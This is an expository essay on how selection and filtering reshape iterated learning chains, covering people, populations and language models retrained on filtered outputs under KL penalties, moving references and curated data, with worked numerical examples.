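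This way of choosing is called the Barker acceptance function in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods, including Gibbs sampling, that sample from a distribution by running a chain that converges to it. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths noticed that psychologists had long used the same formula, under the name Luce choice rule, to model how people choose between two options. A person making repeated choices could therefore act as one component of a sampling program.

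In their method, a computer proposes a small random change to an object, and a person chooses whether the old or the new version belongs to a given category. The proposals are symmetric (the computer is as likely to suggest y from x as x from y), so they don't bias the result. The chain therefore settles into a distribution that depends only on the person's fitness values, which here are the probabilities the person assigns to objects in the category.

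The researchers tested the method on categories they had taught, so they knew what the chains should recover. Participants learned to tell farmed fish, whose heights clustered around an average, from ocean fish, which could be any height in a range. The farmed fish averaged 3.66 or 4.72 cm in height, depending on the group. Participants then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm. The incumbent appeared on a random side of the screen, and participants did not know which fish it was.

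The average height in the chains matched the training well, and groups trained on more varied fish produced more varied chains, but the spread was generally too wide. Sanborn and Griffiths suggest that participants either misperceived some heights or chose less consistently than they would under the rule. They also excluded eight of the 50 participants because chains with different starting heights had not crossed, so the results cover only people whose chains passed a basic check for convergence.

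Some judges are more decisive than the rule allows. Sanborn and Griffiths represent this by raising each fitness value to a power γ before comparing them. At γ = 1, the judge follows the original rule, and as γ grows, it chooses the fitter option more reliably. The chain settles at fitness to the power γ when proposals are symmetric, and at the prior multiplied by fitness to the power γ when the candidates come from learners. In the example, γ = 10 gives B a share of 98%, the same as ten filtered outputs. A very decisive judge can nearly eliminate the influence of the prior even if its preferences are mild, as long as they are consistent.

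Choosing between pairs can also be slow. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Marjieh and colleagues, 2020) points out that each choice gives relatively little information and that small proposed changes explore the possibilities slowly. A short chain may therefore stay close to its starting point even if the judge has clear preferences.

### Selection as Bayesian updating

A round of selection has the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule. Suchow, Bourgin and Griffiths, in *Evolution in Mind* (2017), compare it with the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in which each type leaves offspring in proportion to its fitness:

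new share of i = old share of i × fitness of i / average fitness

This is Bayes' rule if shares stand for probabilities and fitness for likelihood. The judge that preferred brevity raised the share of brief passages from 40% to 57%. Someone who gave a hypothesis a prior of 40% and then saw evidence twice as likely under that hypothesis as under its rival would also reach 57%.

Statisticians use this likeness in a method called the particle filter. The program draws a set of hypotheses from the prior, weights each by how well it predicts the data, and then draws a new set in proportion to those weights. Suchow and colleagues note that this is formally equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model with selection, a standard model in population genetics in which each generation has a fixed size and is made by copying members of the previous one.

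Z(h) is the probability that an output passes the filter if h produced it. Multiplying it by the prior and rescaling therefore gives the probability a Bayesian would assign to h after learning only that one output had passed. With ten outputs, the result is the probability after learning that all ten had passed. In the replicator equation, shares carry over between generations, so fitness multiplies them again each round and the fittest type eventually takes over. Fitness doesn't build up this way in the filtered chain because every new learner starts from the original prior.

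But the arithmetic is the same whether or not fitness is evidence that a hypothesis is true. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* describes the equivalence as already known. There, the environment determines fitness, so a population that adapts to its environment can be said to learn about it. In a chain with a judge, the judge's preferences determine fitness. Suppose one judge passes 95% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones. A second judge that passes confident and hesitant answers at those same rates moves the chain towards confidence exactly as strongly as the first moves it towards correctness.

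A filter can add real evidence, as the external rule-checker did in Ren and colleagues' experiment with the light. But even a judge that is usually right can push the chain toward a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake repeatedly. In the example, ten passes multiply the odds of B to A by 236, as ten independent pieces of evidence would. If the judge consistently favours "b", whether or not "b" is correct, the tenth pass adds almost no evidence beyond the first, yet it multiplies the odds by the same factor.

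## When variants compete in a population

In the single filtered chain, every learner has exactly one successor, however often its outputs fail the filter. In a population, by contrast, if 50,000 passages compete for 35,000 places in a training set, a style with twice the fitness of another gets twice as many places per passage, so more of the next generation learns from it. If those learners copy the style, it starts the next round with a larger share and gains again. Selection then compounds over the generations, and multiplying the prior by fitness no longer gives the right answer in general.

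### The language dynamical equation

Nowak, Komarova and Niyogi (2002), in *Computational and evolutionary aspects of language*, describe a large population in which each person speaks one of several languages. People who communicate well have more children, and the children learn their parents' language, sometimes with mistakes. The model also has a purely cultural reading, in which good communicators have more influence on what others learn. Griffiths and Kalish write the resulting language dynamical equation in this form, with x here standing for shares of the population:

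dx_i/dt = Σ_j f_j q_ij x_j − φ x_i

Speakers of language j make up a share x_j of the population and have fitness f_j, and q_ij is again the probability that someone who learns from j ends up with i. (Nowak, Komarova and Niyogi reverse the indices, so their Q_ij is the probability of moving from i to j.) The average fitness is φ = Σ_k f_k x_k, and subtracting φ x_i keeps the shares adding up to one. Fitter variants have more successors here because this equation does not divide by Z(j), which cancelled the advantage of passing the filter more often in the single-chain formula.

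Models usually come in separate generations, which suit a step-by-step version. Brochhagen, Franke and van Rooij (2018), in *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use*, use:

new x_i = Σ_j q_ij f_j x_j / φ

The filter first multiplies each variant's share of the population by its relative fitness, as in the replicator equation. Learning then moves some of the population to other variants. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) covers the case without learning, where selection concentrates the population on the variants with the highest long-run fitness and reduces its diversity.

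### Where the population settles

When the shares stop changing, dx_i/dt is zero for every variant, so:

Σ_j q_ij f_j x_j = φ x_i

Let Q be the matrix of learning probabilities and F the matrix with the fitnesses f_1, f_2 and so on down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The condition becomes QF x = φ x. Multiplying x by QF scales x by φ without changing its proportions, so x is an *eigenvector* of QF and φ is its eigenvalue.

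If learning can turn any variant into any other, possibly over several generations, only one eigenvector of QF has no negative entries, the one with the largest eigenvalue. Since shares cannot be negative, the population settles at this leading eigenvector, rescaled to sum to one. The eigenvalue is the population's average fitness there.

This method requires each variant's fitness to stay constant. *From Quasispecies to Universal Grammar* (Nowak, 2002) notes that the φ term makes the equation nonlinear, but that with constant fitness one can drop the term and study a linear system. If all variants are equally fit, F has no effect on the proportions, and the leading eigenvector is the stationary distribution of the unfiltered chain.

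### From prior times fitness to the fittest variant

Suppose variant A has a prior of 0.8 and a fitness of 1, while variant B has a prior of 0.2 and a fitness of 2. Each learner copies the variant it was shown with probability 1 − m. With probability m, the *fallback rate*, it picks from its prior instead, choosing A 80% of the time and B 20%. A Bayesian sampler would behave this way if its data identified the teacher's variant with probability 1 − m and were otherwise uninformative. Without a filter, B's share would settle at 20% for any m above zero.

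At m = 0.5, someone who learns from A keeps A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and someone who learns from B keeps B with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Doubling the contribution of B, because of its fitness, gives:

φ x_A = 0.9 x_A + 0.8 x_B

φ x_B = 0.1 x_A + 1.2 x_B

The solution with positive shares is φ = 1.37 and x_B = 0.37. This is B's share just after learning. The filter then doubles B's weight and raises its share to 0.74 / 1.37, or 54%. The same calculation for other fallback rates gives:

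| Fallback rate (m) | B's share after learning | B's share after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 92% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The extremes, m = 1 and m = 0, match the earlier example of short and long passages. When m = 1, the surviving mix is prior times fitness. When m = 0, B takes over completely, as long as some of the population has it at the start. Real learners will usually fall between these extremes.

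For this kind of learner, the resting share also has an explicit formula:

x_i = m P(i) × (1 + r_i + r_i² + r_i³ + …), where r_i = (1 − m) f_i / φ

The first term counts learners who have just fallen back on the prior. The second counts learners who copied one of them, and each later term adds another round of copying and another factor of fitness. At m = 0.1, r is 0.98 for B and 0.49 for A, so a line of learners copying B shrinks by about 2% per generation, while a line copying A shrinks by about half.

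Competition can also make the filter work much faster. At m = 0.1, a population that starts with 20% B reaches 75% B after five generations. In the earlier single chain with ten outputs per generation, the favoured hypothesis had a share of only 7% after ten generations. The population changes faster because it already contains the fitter variant, which just has to be copied more often, while the single chain changes only when a learner switches hypotheses by mistake.

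### How noise can lose a better variant

B never disappears in this example because a fifth of all fallbacks produce it. An improvement that learners almost never reach from their prior can disappear. Nowak explains this with a theory that the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster developed for molecules that copy themselves imperfectly. If a fast-copying type has fitness a_1, and its mutants have fitness a_2 and almost never turn back into the original, the original survives only if it copies itself accurately with probability greater than a_2 / a_1.

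With fitnesses of 2 and 1, learners must therefore copy B correctly more than half the time. If B's prior is effectively zero, its share after learning settles at 1 − 2m for fallback rates m below 0.5, and at zero above that. A small prior makes the decline around this *error threshold* more gradual. With the same filter strength and a prior of 1%, B settles at 80% when m = 0.1, 41% when m = 0.3, 7% when m = 0.5 and 2% when m = 0.7.

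The threshold is harder to meet for variants with more parts. If a variant has L parts and learners copy each part correctly with probability q, they copy the whole variant correctly with probability q^L. A variant with 100 parts and twice the fitness of its rivals needs q above 99.3%. Nowak gives a rough rule that a genome's length should not exceed one divided by the error rate per base. He cites RNA viruses with about 10,000 bases and an error rate of about one in 10,000.

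Fidelity can also decide which of two good variants wins. Suppose C has fitness 2 and learners copy it correctly 60% of the time, while D has fitness 1.5 and they copy it correctly 90% of the time. All errors produce a poor variant with fitness 1, which never turns back into C or D. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the number of C copies by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and D copies by 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. D therefore displaces C, even though the filter favors C. Nowak describes a related effect in which a sequence with very high fitness but low-fitness mutants loses to a less fit sequence with fitter mutants once the mutation rate is high enough.

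Real scores often vary continuously, so there may be no single best variant with a definite prior probability. Dereich and Mörters (2012), in *Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation*, analyse John Kingman's 1978 model of this case. In each generation, a fraction β of the population draws new fitness values from a fixed distribution between 0 and 1, and the rest copy existing members in proportion to fitness. This is the fallback rule with β in place of m.

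Kingman found two possible outcomes. If fallbacks are frequent enough, the population settles into a version of the fixed distribution weighted towards higher scores. If they are rarer, part of the population concentrates ever closer to the maximum score, even if the fixed distribution gives almost no probability to scores that high. For example, if the probability density of new draws falls linearly to zero at the top score, the threshold between the two outcomes is β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, 80% of the population moves towards the top score, and the other 20% spreads evenly over all scores.

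The gap between this group and the maximum shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of generations. But the model assumes an infinite population, which always contains a few members with extremely high scores. With a finite batch, the filter can select only from the outputs the learners produced, so progress may stop well short of the maximum.

### When fitness depends on the rest of the population

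In the original model of language, a language's fitness rises with the number of people who speak it or something similar, because a language is useful if other people understand it. The matrix QF therefore changes as the population changes, and there can be several resting points. The starting mix of languages determines which one the population reaches.

Nowak, Komarova and Niyogi illustrate this with learners who hear 100 sentences and switch to another grammar at random whenever a sentence does not fit their current one. With more than about 30 candidate grammars, the learners make so many mistakes that all the grammars remain about equally common, and no shared language emerges. With fewer, one grammar dominates, but it could be any of several. The paper uses the term "coherence threshold" for the minimum learning accuracy that a shared language requires.

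A small game from Brochhagen and colleagues shows how a population can get stuck with an inferior variant. Two "positive" players who meet earn 2 each, two "negative" players earn 1 each, and players of different types earn nothing. After each round of selection, 10% of each type switch to the other by mistake. Working through their rule shows that a population starting with more than about 74% negatives settles at 86% negatives, while one starting with fewer settles at 11%. Their appendix gives 61%, 90% and 12% because of an algebra slip in the combined formula. Players would earn more if everyone were positive, but when positives are rare, they mostly meet negatives and earn nothing.

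A judge that scores each output against a fixed standard gives each variant a constant fitness, so the eigenvector calculation applies. A judge that rewards agreement with the most common answer makes fitness depend on the mix of variants, as in the game. A rule that keeps the top 70% of a batch does too, as seen when the brief passages' advantage grew with their share. When fitness depends on the mix, one has to simulate the generations or solve for the resting points directly.

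### Models that combine learning and selection

Brochhagen and colleagues use the step-by-step equation to study why the word "some" usually suggests "not all". Most linguists think that "some" has a simple meaning that leaves "all" open, and that listeners infer "not all" because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". The alternative is that the word's meaning itself excludes "all". Each of the model's 432 types of speaker has a set of word meanings and uses them either literally or inferentially. The learners' prior favours simple meanings, and fitness is the average success of communication.

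The researchers ran 1,000 simulated populations for 50 rounds under each of several conditions. With selection alone and speakers who reliably chose the most useful message, the type that combined the simple meaning with inference was the most common in only 11 populations. Types that built "not all" into the meaning were the most common in 913. With learning alone, and learners who nearly always adopted the type they judged most probable, simple meanings with inference were the most common in all 1,000. Six versions that attached the same meanings to different words shared the population about equally, because they were equally easy to learn. When selection and learning acted together, one of these versions could become dominant, because speakers of the most common version were understood more often.

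The learners' prior therefore favored one of two ways of communicating that worked about equally well, and selection then led the populations to a shared convention. This result depends on how the researchers measured simplicity. They acknowledge that adding one basic symbol to their notation would make "none or all", the most complex meaning, one of the simplest. The populations had also leveled off after fifty rounds, but they may have changed further if the simulation had continued.

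Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, study selection among teachers. Each learner makes one new observation of an unknown probability distribution, updates its belief and passes a compressed version to the next generation. When learners choose teachers at random, limits below about 7 bits leave later generations worse off than the first. In a variant of the model, the probability of choosing a teacher with a given belief is proportional to:

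share of that belief × exp(score / τ)

The score measures how well the belief matches the true distribution, and a lower τ makes learners more selective, so the exponential acts as the belief's fitness. With strong selection, the population made progress even with limits of about 2 bits, but below that it learned nothing useful. Strong selection can therefore make up for poor copying only up to a point, as the error threshold would suggest.

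When selection was strong, populations with moderately lossy communication improved faster than those with nearly perfect communication, although they often stopped improving after a few generations. Compression tended to make beliefs more confident, and selection then removed those that were confident but wrong. This worked because the score came from the true distribution and so gave learners extra information about it.

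### Selecting learners instead of outputs

So far, selection has changed which variants learners encounter, but not the learners' prior. The prior can change, however, if selection determines which learners have successors and those successors inherit their predecessors' way of learning. The same can happen when a developer scores several models and builds the next generation from the best one, rather than training a fresh copy of the original on that model's outputs.

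In the fallback example, let m be 0.5, and suppose that half the learners give B a prior of 20% and the other half give it 40%. Each new learner inherits its teacher's prior and learns from its teacher's output. Once each group has reached its own resting mix, the average fitness is 1.37 in the first group and 1.56 in the second, so the second group grows about 14% faster per generation. After 20 generations, it makes up 93% of the population. The filter acts only on A and B, but because it favours learners who tend to produce B, it also changes the mix of priors in the population.

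Nowak, Komarova and Niyogi give a general equation for this process. Children inherit a learning mechanism, with occasional mutations, and use it to learn a language from their parents. Each mechanism has its own matrix of learning probabilities. Without mutation, selection often eliminates all but one mechanism, though several sometimes coexist.

Smith and Kirby (2008), in *Natural selection for communication favours the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, ask which learners such selection favours. They compare samplers and maximisers, each with no bias, a weak bias or a strong bias towards regular languages. A learner's fitness is its chance of arriving at the same language as others who learn from the same community, so no language is inherently better than another.

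Maximisers outcompete samplers. A maximiser with either bias communicates 12% to 39% more successfully in a population of samplers than the samplers do with one another. A sampler in a population of biased maximisers achieves at most 60% of the maximisers' success. Always choosing the most probable language makes learners with similar data more likely to agree, because sampling adds random differences.

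Selection has much less effect on the strength of the bias. In Smith and Kirby's example, the three fully regular languages have a total prior of 12% under the weak bias and 30% under the strong one, but maximisers speak them 75% of the time in both cases. Because maximisers behave identically under both biases, selection favours neither. If a strong bias reduces fitness at all, selection favours a weak one. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* (Smith, 2018) describes this kind of effect as culture masking individual biases from selection.

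Two models that behave alike in a chain could therefore have different priors, and selecting on that behaviour would not remove the difference. It could affect their behaviour if conditions change, for example if the models receive much less data or start to sample instead of maximising. In Smith and Kirby's example, switching to sampling would cut the share of regular languages from 75% to 12% in the population with the weak bias, but only to 30% in the one with the strong bias.

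## How retraining choices decide whether the starting model still matters

In the population models, the fallback rate set how much of the prior survived selection. Developers have similar control when they train one model on another's filtered output, because they choose what each round starts from, what it has to stay close to and how much outside data it includes. Depending on these choices, the starting model's tendencies can last indefinitely or almost vanish within a few rounds.

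Suppose a starting model gives output A 80% of the time and output B 20% of the time. A reward function scores A at 0 and B at 0.69, so exp(r), the exponential of the reward, is 1 for A and about 2 for B.

### A fixed reference model

Reinforcement learning for language models usually raises the average reward while penalising the new model for moving away from a reference model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model that training starts from, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise is:

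average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the new model and π_ref the reference. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far apart they are:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The divergence is zero if the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as the new model puts more probability on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

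With β = 1, a model that stays at 20% B earns an average reward of 0.14 and pays no penalty. A model that always gives B earns 0.69 but pays 1.61, for a total of −0.92. A model that gives B a third of the time earns 0.23 and pays 0.05, for a total of 0.18, which is the best possible. To see why, write

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to maximise then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the new model, and the second is best when π equals π*. So the optimum is the reference times exp(r/β), which is prior times fitness with the reference as the prior. In the example, B's share is 0.4 / 1.2, or 33%.

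If the next generation is trained with the same penalty for moving away from the same reference, B's optimal share is again 33%, whatever happened in between. β then determines how strongly the reference still affects the result. B's share is 26% at β = 2, 50% at β = 0.5 and 99.6% at β = 0.1.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula, which is much older than language models, to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior and exp(r/β) as evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same solution holds for rewards based on human preferences and for rewards based on correct answers. The algorithms in use only approximate this solution.

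A fixed reference keeps the new model fluent and its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, but it also limits what reward can achieve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an output with zero probability under the reference stays at zero. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but the probability of a whole passage can be tiny, and at β = 1 this reward function would only raise a probability of one in a million to two in a million.

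### Moving the reference

A developer can instead take the latest model as the new reference in each round. The reward then multiplies the result of the previous round, and after t rounds the optimum is:

π_t(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(t r(y)/β)

The odds of B to A start at one to four and double every round, so B's share goes from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and, after five rounds, 89%. With enough rounds, the highest-scoring output's share approaches 100%.

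Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that k such rounds have the same optimum as one round with the original reference and a penalty of β/k. Five rounds at β = 5 would therefore give B the same 33% as one round at β = 1. A penalty towards the latest model limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total.

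Developers have practical reasons for moving the reference. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers trained a small reasoning model for a long time and found that the KL term increasingly dominated the training objective, so the model stopped improving. They reset the reference to a recent version of the model when validation scores fell sharply or levelled off. Their β was only 0.0001. With the rewards in the example and a fixed reference, the optimum at that setting would multiply the odds of B by 2 to the power of 10,000, so such a small penalty can affect the course of training but hardly constrains the optimum. They kept the penalty because it made training more stable and preserved some variety in the outputs. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes resets on a fixed schedule in training that rewards shorter reasoning, where the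 moving reference guards against one large jump to very short answers.

Another argument for resets is theoretical and concerns whether training reaches the optimum at all. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the starting model gives a best answer at least one time in six, yet a basic reinforcement learning algorithm needs exponentially many steps to learn it. The algorithm strengthens an answer partly in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so a common, fairly good answer can crowd out a rarer, better one. The average reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best answer falls almost to zero, which leaves the model almost no signal to learn from.

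A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak to allow a near-optimal result, and a weak penalty pulls the model back only after the best answer has almost disappeared. With resets, the penalty can be strong because many small steps add up. Huang and colleagues prove that this works for a simplified class of models that learn on top of fixed features.

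Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues also suggest that the route matters. They trained four small models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model as an imperfect stand-in for a larger "gold" model that judged the results. For the smaller of two Pythia models, resetting the reference every 200 steps raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written one from 62% to 78%. Resets also clearly improved results for two other models and made no real difference for the fourth. Weakening the fixed penalty did not produce the same gain, even on a schedule that gave the same exact optimum as resetting in every round. On a broader set of instructions, however, resets beat a fixed penalty for only one of three model sizes, so the advantage may depend on the task.

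Some developers drop the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams did so for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Without a penalty, the optimum in every round is the highest-scoring output, and the starting model affects only how far training gets towards it.

### Retraining on chosen outputs

Selection can have the same effect without any penalty or reinforcement learning. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the ones users pick to enlarge have gone into a public data set. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens if each new model trains on such choices.

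In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one, with probabilities proportional to exp(r). The next model matches the distribution of the picks exactly. As K grows large, the update approaches:

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) under p_t)

This is the replicator equation with exp(r) as fitness. After t rounds, the result is the starting model times exp(t r), which is what one round of reinforcement learning with β = 1/t would give. Five rounds of picking therefore bring B to 89%, as five rounds with a moving reference did at β = 1, but without anyone having to write down a reward function.

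The change is slower when users have fewer outputs to choose from, because choosing among K outputs can multiply an output's share by at most K in one round. If users choose between two outputs, B reaches 25% after one round and 55% after five. With four, it reaches 29% and 76%.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least:

(K − 1)/K × (variance of exp(r)) / (maximum of exp(r))

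In the example, the average starts at 1.2 and the variance at 0.16. With K = 2, the average is guaranteed to rise by 0.04 and actually rises by 0.053. It keeps rising only while the model produces both better and worse outputs. The variance eventually vanishes, and the chain converges to the starting model restricted to its highest-scoring outputs, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

So the starting model has a lasting influence even here. An output that it never produces stays absent from the result, however high its score. The starting model also sets the ratio between outputs with equal scores. Suppose B comes in two wordings, which the starting model produces 15% and 5% of the time. If both have an exp(r) of 2, they end at 75% and 25%, keeping the original ratio of three to one. If the rarer wording has an exp(r) of 2.1 instead, its share eventually approaches 100%, but it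 needs 23 rounds to overtake the other wording.

### More than one judge

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) adds a second selector. The developer chooses which outputs to train on, and then the public chooses which outputs of the released model to share. If some outputs are top choices for both, the chain converges to the starting model restricted to those outputs. If they share no top choice, the developer's favourites survive and the public only decides among them. The developer has this advantage because the paper assumes that the next model exactly matches the developer's selection. If both selections shaped the next model in full, each round would multiply an output's probability by a factor from each selection, and the chain would converge to the output with the highest total reward.

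The starting model matters less when the picks don't all follow the same reward function. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* analyzes a case where each pick follows one of two reward functions, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. If each reward function strongly prefers its own region of outputs, the final split between the regions approaches those probabilities, whatever the split was at the start. The starting model then affects only the mix of outputs within each region.

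With weaker preferences, the result can be lopsided. Suppose the first judge doubles the weight of B, a second doubles the weight of A, and both have many outputs to choose from. B settles at 80% if the first judge makes 60% of the picks, and A disappears if that judge makes at least two-thirds.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study the same update with an adversarial second judge, such as a rival company that pays people to pick bad outputs. The average reward, as real users score it, is guaranteed to keep rising if their scores correlate positively with the second judge's across the model's outputs, but it may fall if the correlation is negative. Adding real data does not solve the problem by itself, because the adversarial picks still shape the rest of the training set.

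### When the filter replaces the starting model

In these theories, selection only changes the proportions of outputs the starting model already produces. A model that generalises from its training data can also produce outputs the starting model did not. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that fits a linear relationship to data, generates new data from that fit and retrains on the points a verifier accepts.

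The verifier has its own estimate of the relationship and accepts points that lie close enough to it. If the model's line lies above the verifier's, the verifier rejects more of the points above the model's line than of those below it, so the next fit moves down towards the verifier's line. Yi and colleagues prove that the remaining gap shrinks geometrically on average, and that if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's estimate regardless of the original fit.

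A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the end point. In the single filtered chain, a stricter filter did move the end point because every learner came back to the same prior, but nothing here pulls the model back that way.

This also explains why filtered retraining can look better at first than it does later. A model trained on a little real data has a noisy estimate, and the verifier removes some of the noise. Over further rounds, the verifier's error makes up a growing share of the remaining error. Unless the verifier is unbiased, the gains level off or reverse.

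The proof covers only linear regression, and the starting model may have a more lasting effect in other settings. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. The final generator scored 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images (lower is better). The researchers attribute the remaining gap partly to the lack of variety in the original 500 images.

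### Mixing in reference data

Another way to preserve the starting model's tendencies is to add reference data in every round. If a fraction α of the training data comes from the reference and the rest from the latest model's filtered output, the next model is:

p_{t+1}(x) = α p_ref(x) + (1 − α) × (share of x in the filtered output)

If half the data comes from the starting model and users choose from many outputs, B reaches 27% after one round and 36% after five, then settles at 37%. The algebra is the same as for learners with a fallback rate of 0.5.

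Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that such a chain converges. For large K, the resting point they give matches the formula for those learners, with α as the fallback rate and the reference as the prior. This formula does not include the model that began the chain. If the developer mixes in human text instead of the starting model's output, the human text is the anchor and the starting model's influence fades.

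Even with a small K, the proof requires a lot of reference data. Zhao and colleagues prove convergence only when α exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is half for a choice between two outputs and three-quarters for a choice among four. What happens below that level is an open question. Under the same condition, Ferbach and colleagues prove a loose upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference. With two-thirds reference data and K = 2, the bound allows B to reach about 75%, but the update brings it only to 23%.

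Mixing differs from a KL penalty when the filter is very strong. If half the training data is reference data, A always keeps at least half its original share, or 40% of all outputs. A KL penalty gives no such floor. If exp(r) for B were 1,000 instead of 2, a fixed reference with β = 1 would leave A with only 0.4%. The floor helps preserve variety, and Ferbach and colleagues found that it kept image classes roughly balanced. But it is a drawback if the developer wants to remove A, because the reference data puts A back in every round.

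Reference data also makes the end point less sensitive to small errors in the reward. Zhao and colleagues show that when retraining includes reference data, a small change in the rewards moves the end point only a little. Without that data, the slight advantage of one wording of B over another eventually determined the end point.

### Restarting from the base model

The developer must also decide whether each round continues from the latest model or returns to the original base model. Ferbach and colleagues and Falahati and colleagues both assume that each new model matches its training data exactly. Under that assumption, the choice makes no difference, because the new model keeps nothing of the model that training started from.

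Real training usually leaves some of a model's earlier tendencies in place. Suppose each round moves the model halfway from its old mix to the mix in the filtered data. If every round restarts from the base model, the old mix is always 80% A and 20% B. The calculation is then the same as with half reference data, so B reaches 27% after one round and 36% after five, and settles at 37%. If every round continues from the latest model, B also reaches 27% after one round, but it reaches 60% after five and eventually approaches 100%.

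Restarting has much less effect when training overwrites more, because the new data then replaces more of the prior that the restart restored. If each round replaces 90% of the old tendencies, B reaches 75% after five rounds with restarts and 85% without them.

How much of a base model's habits survive in a real model probably depends on the amount of data and the length of training, and it may vary from one behaviour to another. They seem most likely to survive on requests that the filtered text doesn't cover. The drawback of restarting is that each new model loses whatever its predecessor learned but didn't express in the text.

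### How far a short chain gets

Few real chains run long enough to reach their limits. Guo and colleagues ran ten generations, and Yi and colleagues ran 15 rounds with a language model. After so few rounds, it can be hard to tell where a chain will end up. The table gives B's share under several designs, with β = 1. Designs with a fixed reference use the starting model as that reference. The last column shows the same calculation for a starting model that gives B only 1% of the time.

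| Design | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | Long run | After 5 rounds, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty towards the starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2% |
| KL penalty towards the latest model | 33% | 89% | 100% | 24% |
| Retraining on picks between two outputs | 25% | 55% | 100% | 4% |
| Retraining on picks among many outputs, one-tenth reference data | 32% | 75% | 84% | 17% |
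| Retraining on picks among many outputs, half reference data | 27% | 36% | 37% | 3% |

After five rounds, the chain with one-tenth reference data is well ahead of the chain trained on picks between two outputs, although only the second chain ends at 100%. The starting share matters just as much. With a moving reference, B rises in five rounds from 20% to 89%, but from 1% to only 24%.

With a moving reference, the number of rounds B needs to reach half of all outputs is:

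t = β × log(starting odds of A to B) / (reward of B − reward of A)

At β = 1, B takes two rounds to reach half the outputs if it starts at 20%, seven if it starts at 1%, and twenty if it starts at one in a million. In the last case, a sample of a thousand outputs would almost certainly contain no B after five rounds, and would contain about one on average after ten, when B is only ten rounds from reaching half.

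## Tests with chains of people

Chains of people drift towards their prior when nothing rewards one answer over another, as the experiments with lines and colour words showed. The theory predicts that if answers earn a score, the chain will settle between the answers people find natural and the answers that score best. *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* (Thompson and Griffiths, 2021) tested this prediction with 1,250 people and a virtual arrowhead.

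### Designing an arrowhead

Each arrowhead had a length and a base width, both between 50 and 150 pixels. A participant saw the previous person's arrowhead for three seconds and rebuilt it from memory with two sliders. The participant then tested four variations, each within 30 pixels of the reconstruction, and learned after each test how many calories the arrowhead had earned on a virtual hunt. Finally, the participant made one more arrowhead, which determined a cash bonus and went to the next person. Each chain had ten generations.

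The best possible arrowhead earned 1,000 calories, and scores fell smoothly as an arrowhead's width or length moved away from the best value. The researchers created four environments by setting the best width and the best length to either 75 or 115 pixels, and ran 25 chains in each environment.

In a fifth condition, also with 25 chains, participants only rebuilt the arrowhead they had seen. They had no score to improve, so these chains should produce samples from the prior. The arrowheads averaged 103.2 pixels in width and 107.5 in length, which is not a very precise estimate of the prior's average. Preliminary experiments that Thompson and Griffiths reported in 2019 gave 111 and 118 pixels when the first two generations of each chain were left out.

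| Best width and length (pixels) | Distance from the prior in width and length | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 and 115 | 11.8 and 7.5 | 950 |
| 75 and 115 | 28.2 and 7.5 | 934 |
| 115 and 75 | 11.8 and 32.5 | 883 |
| 75 and 75 | 28.2 and 32.5 | 856 |

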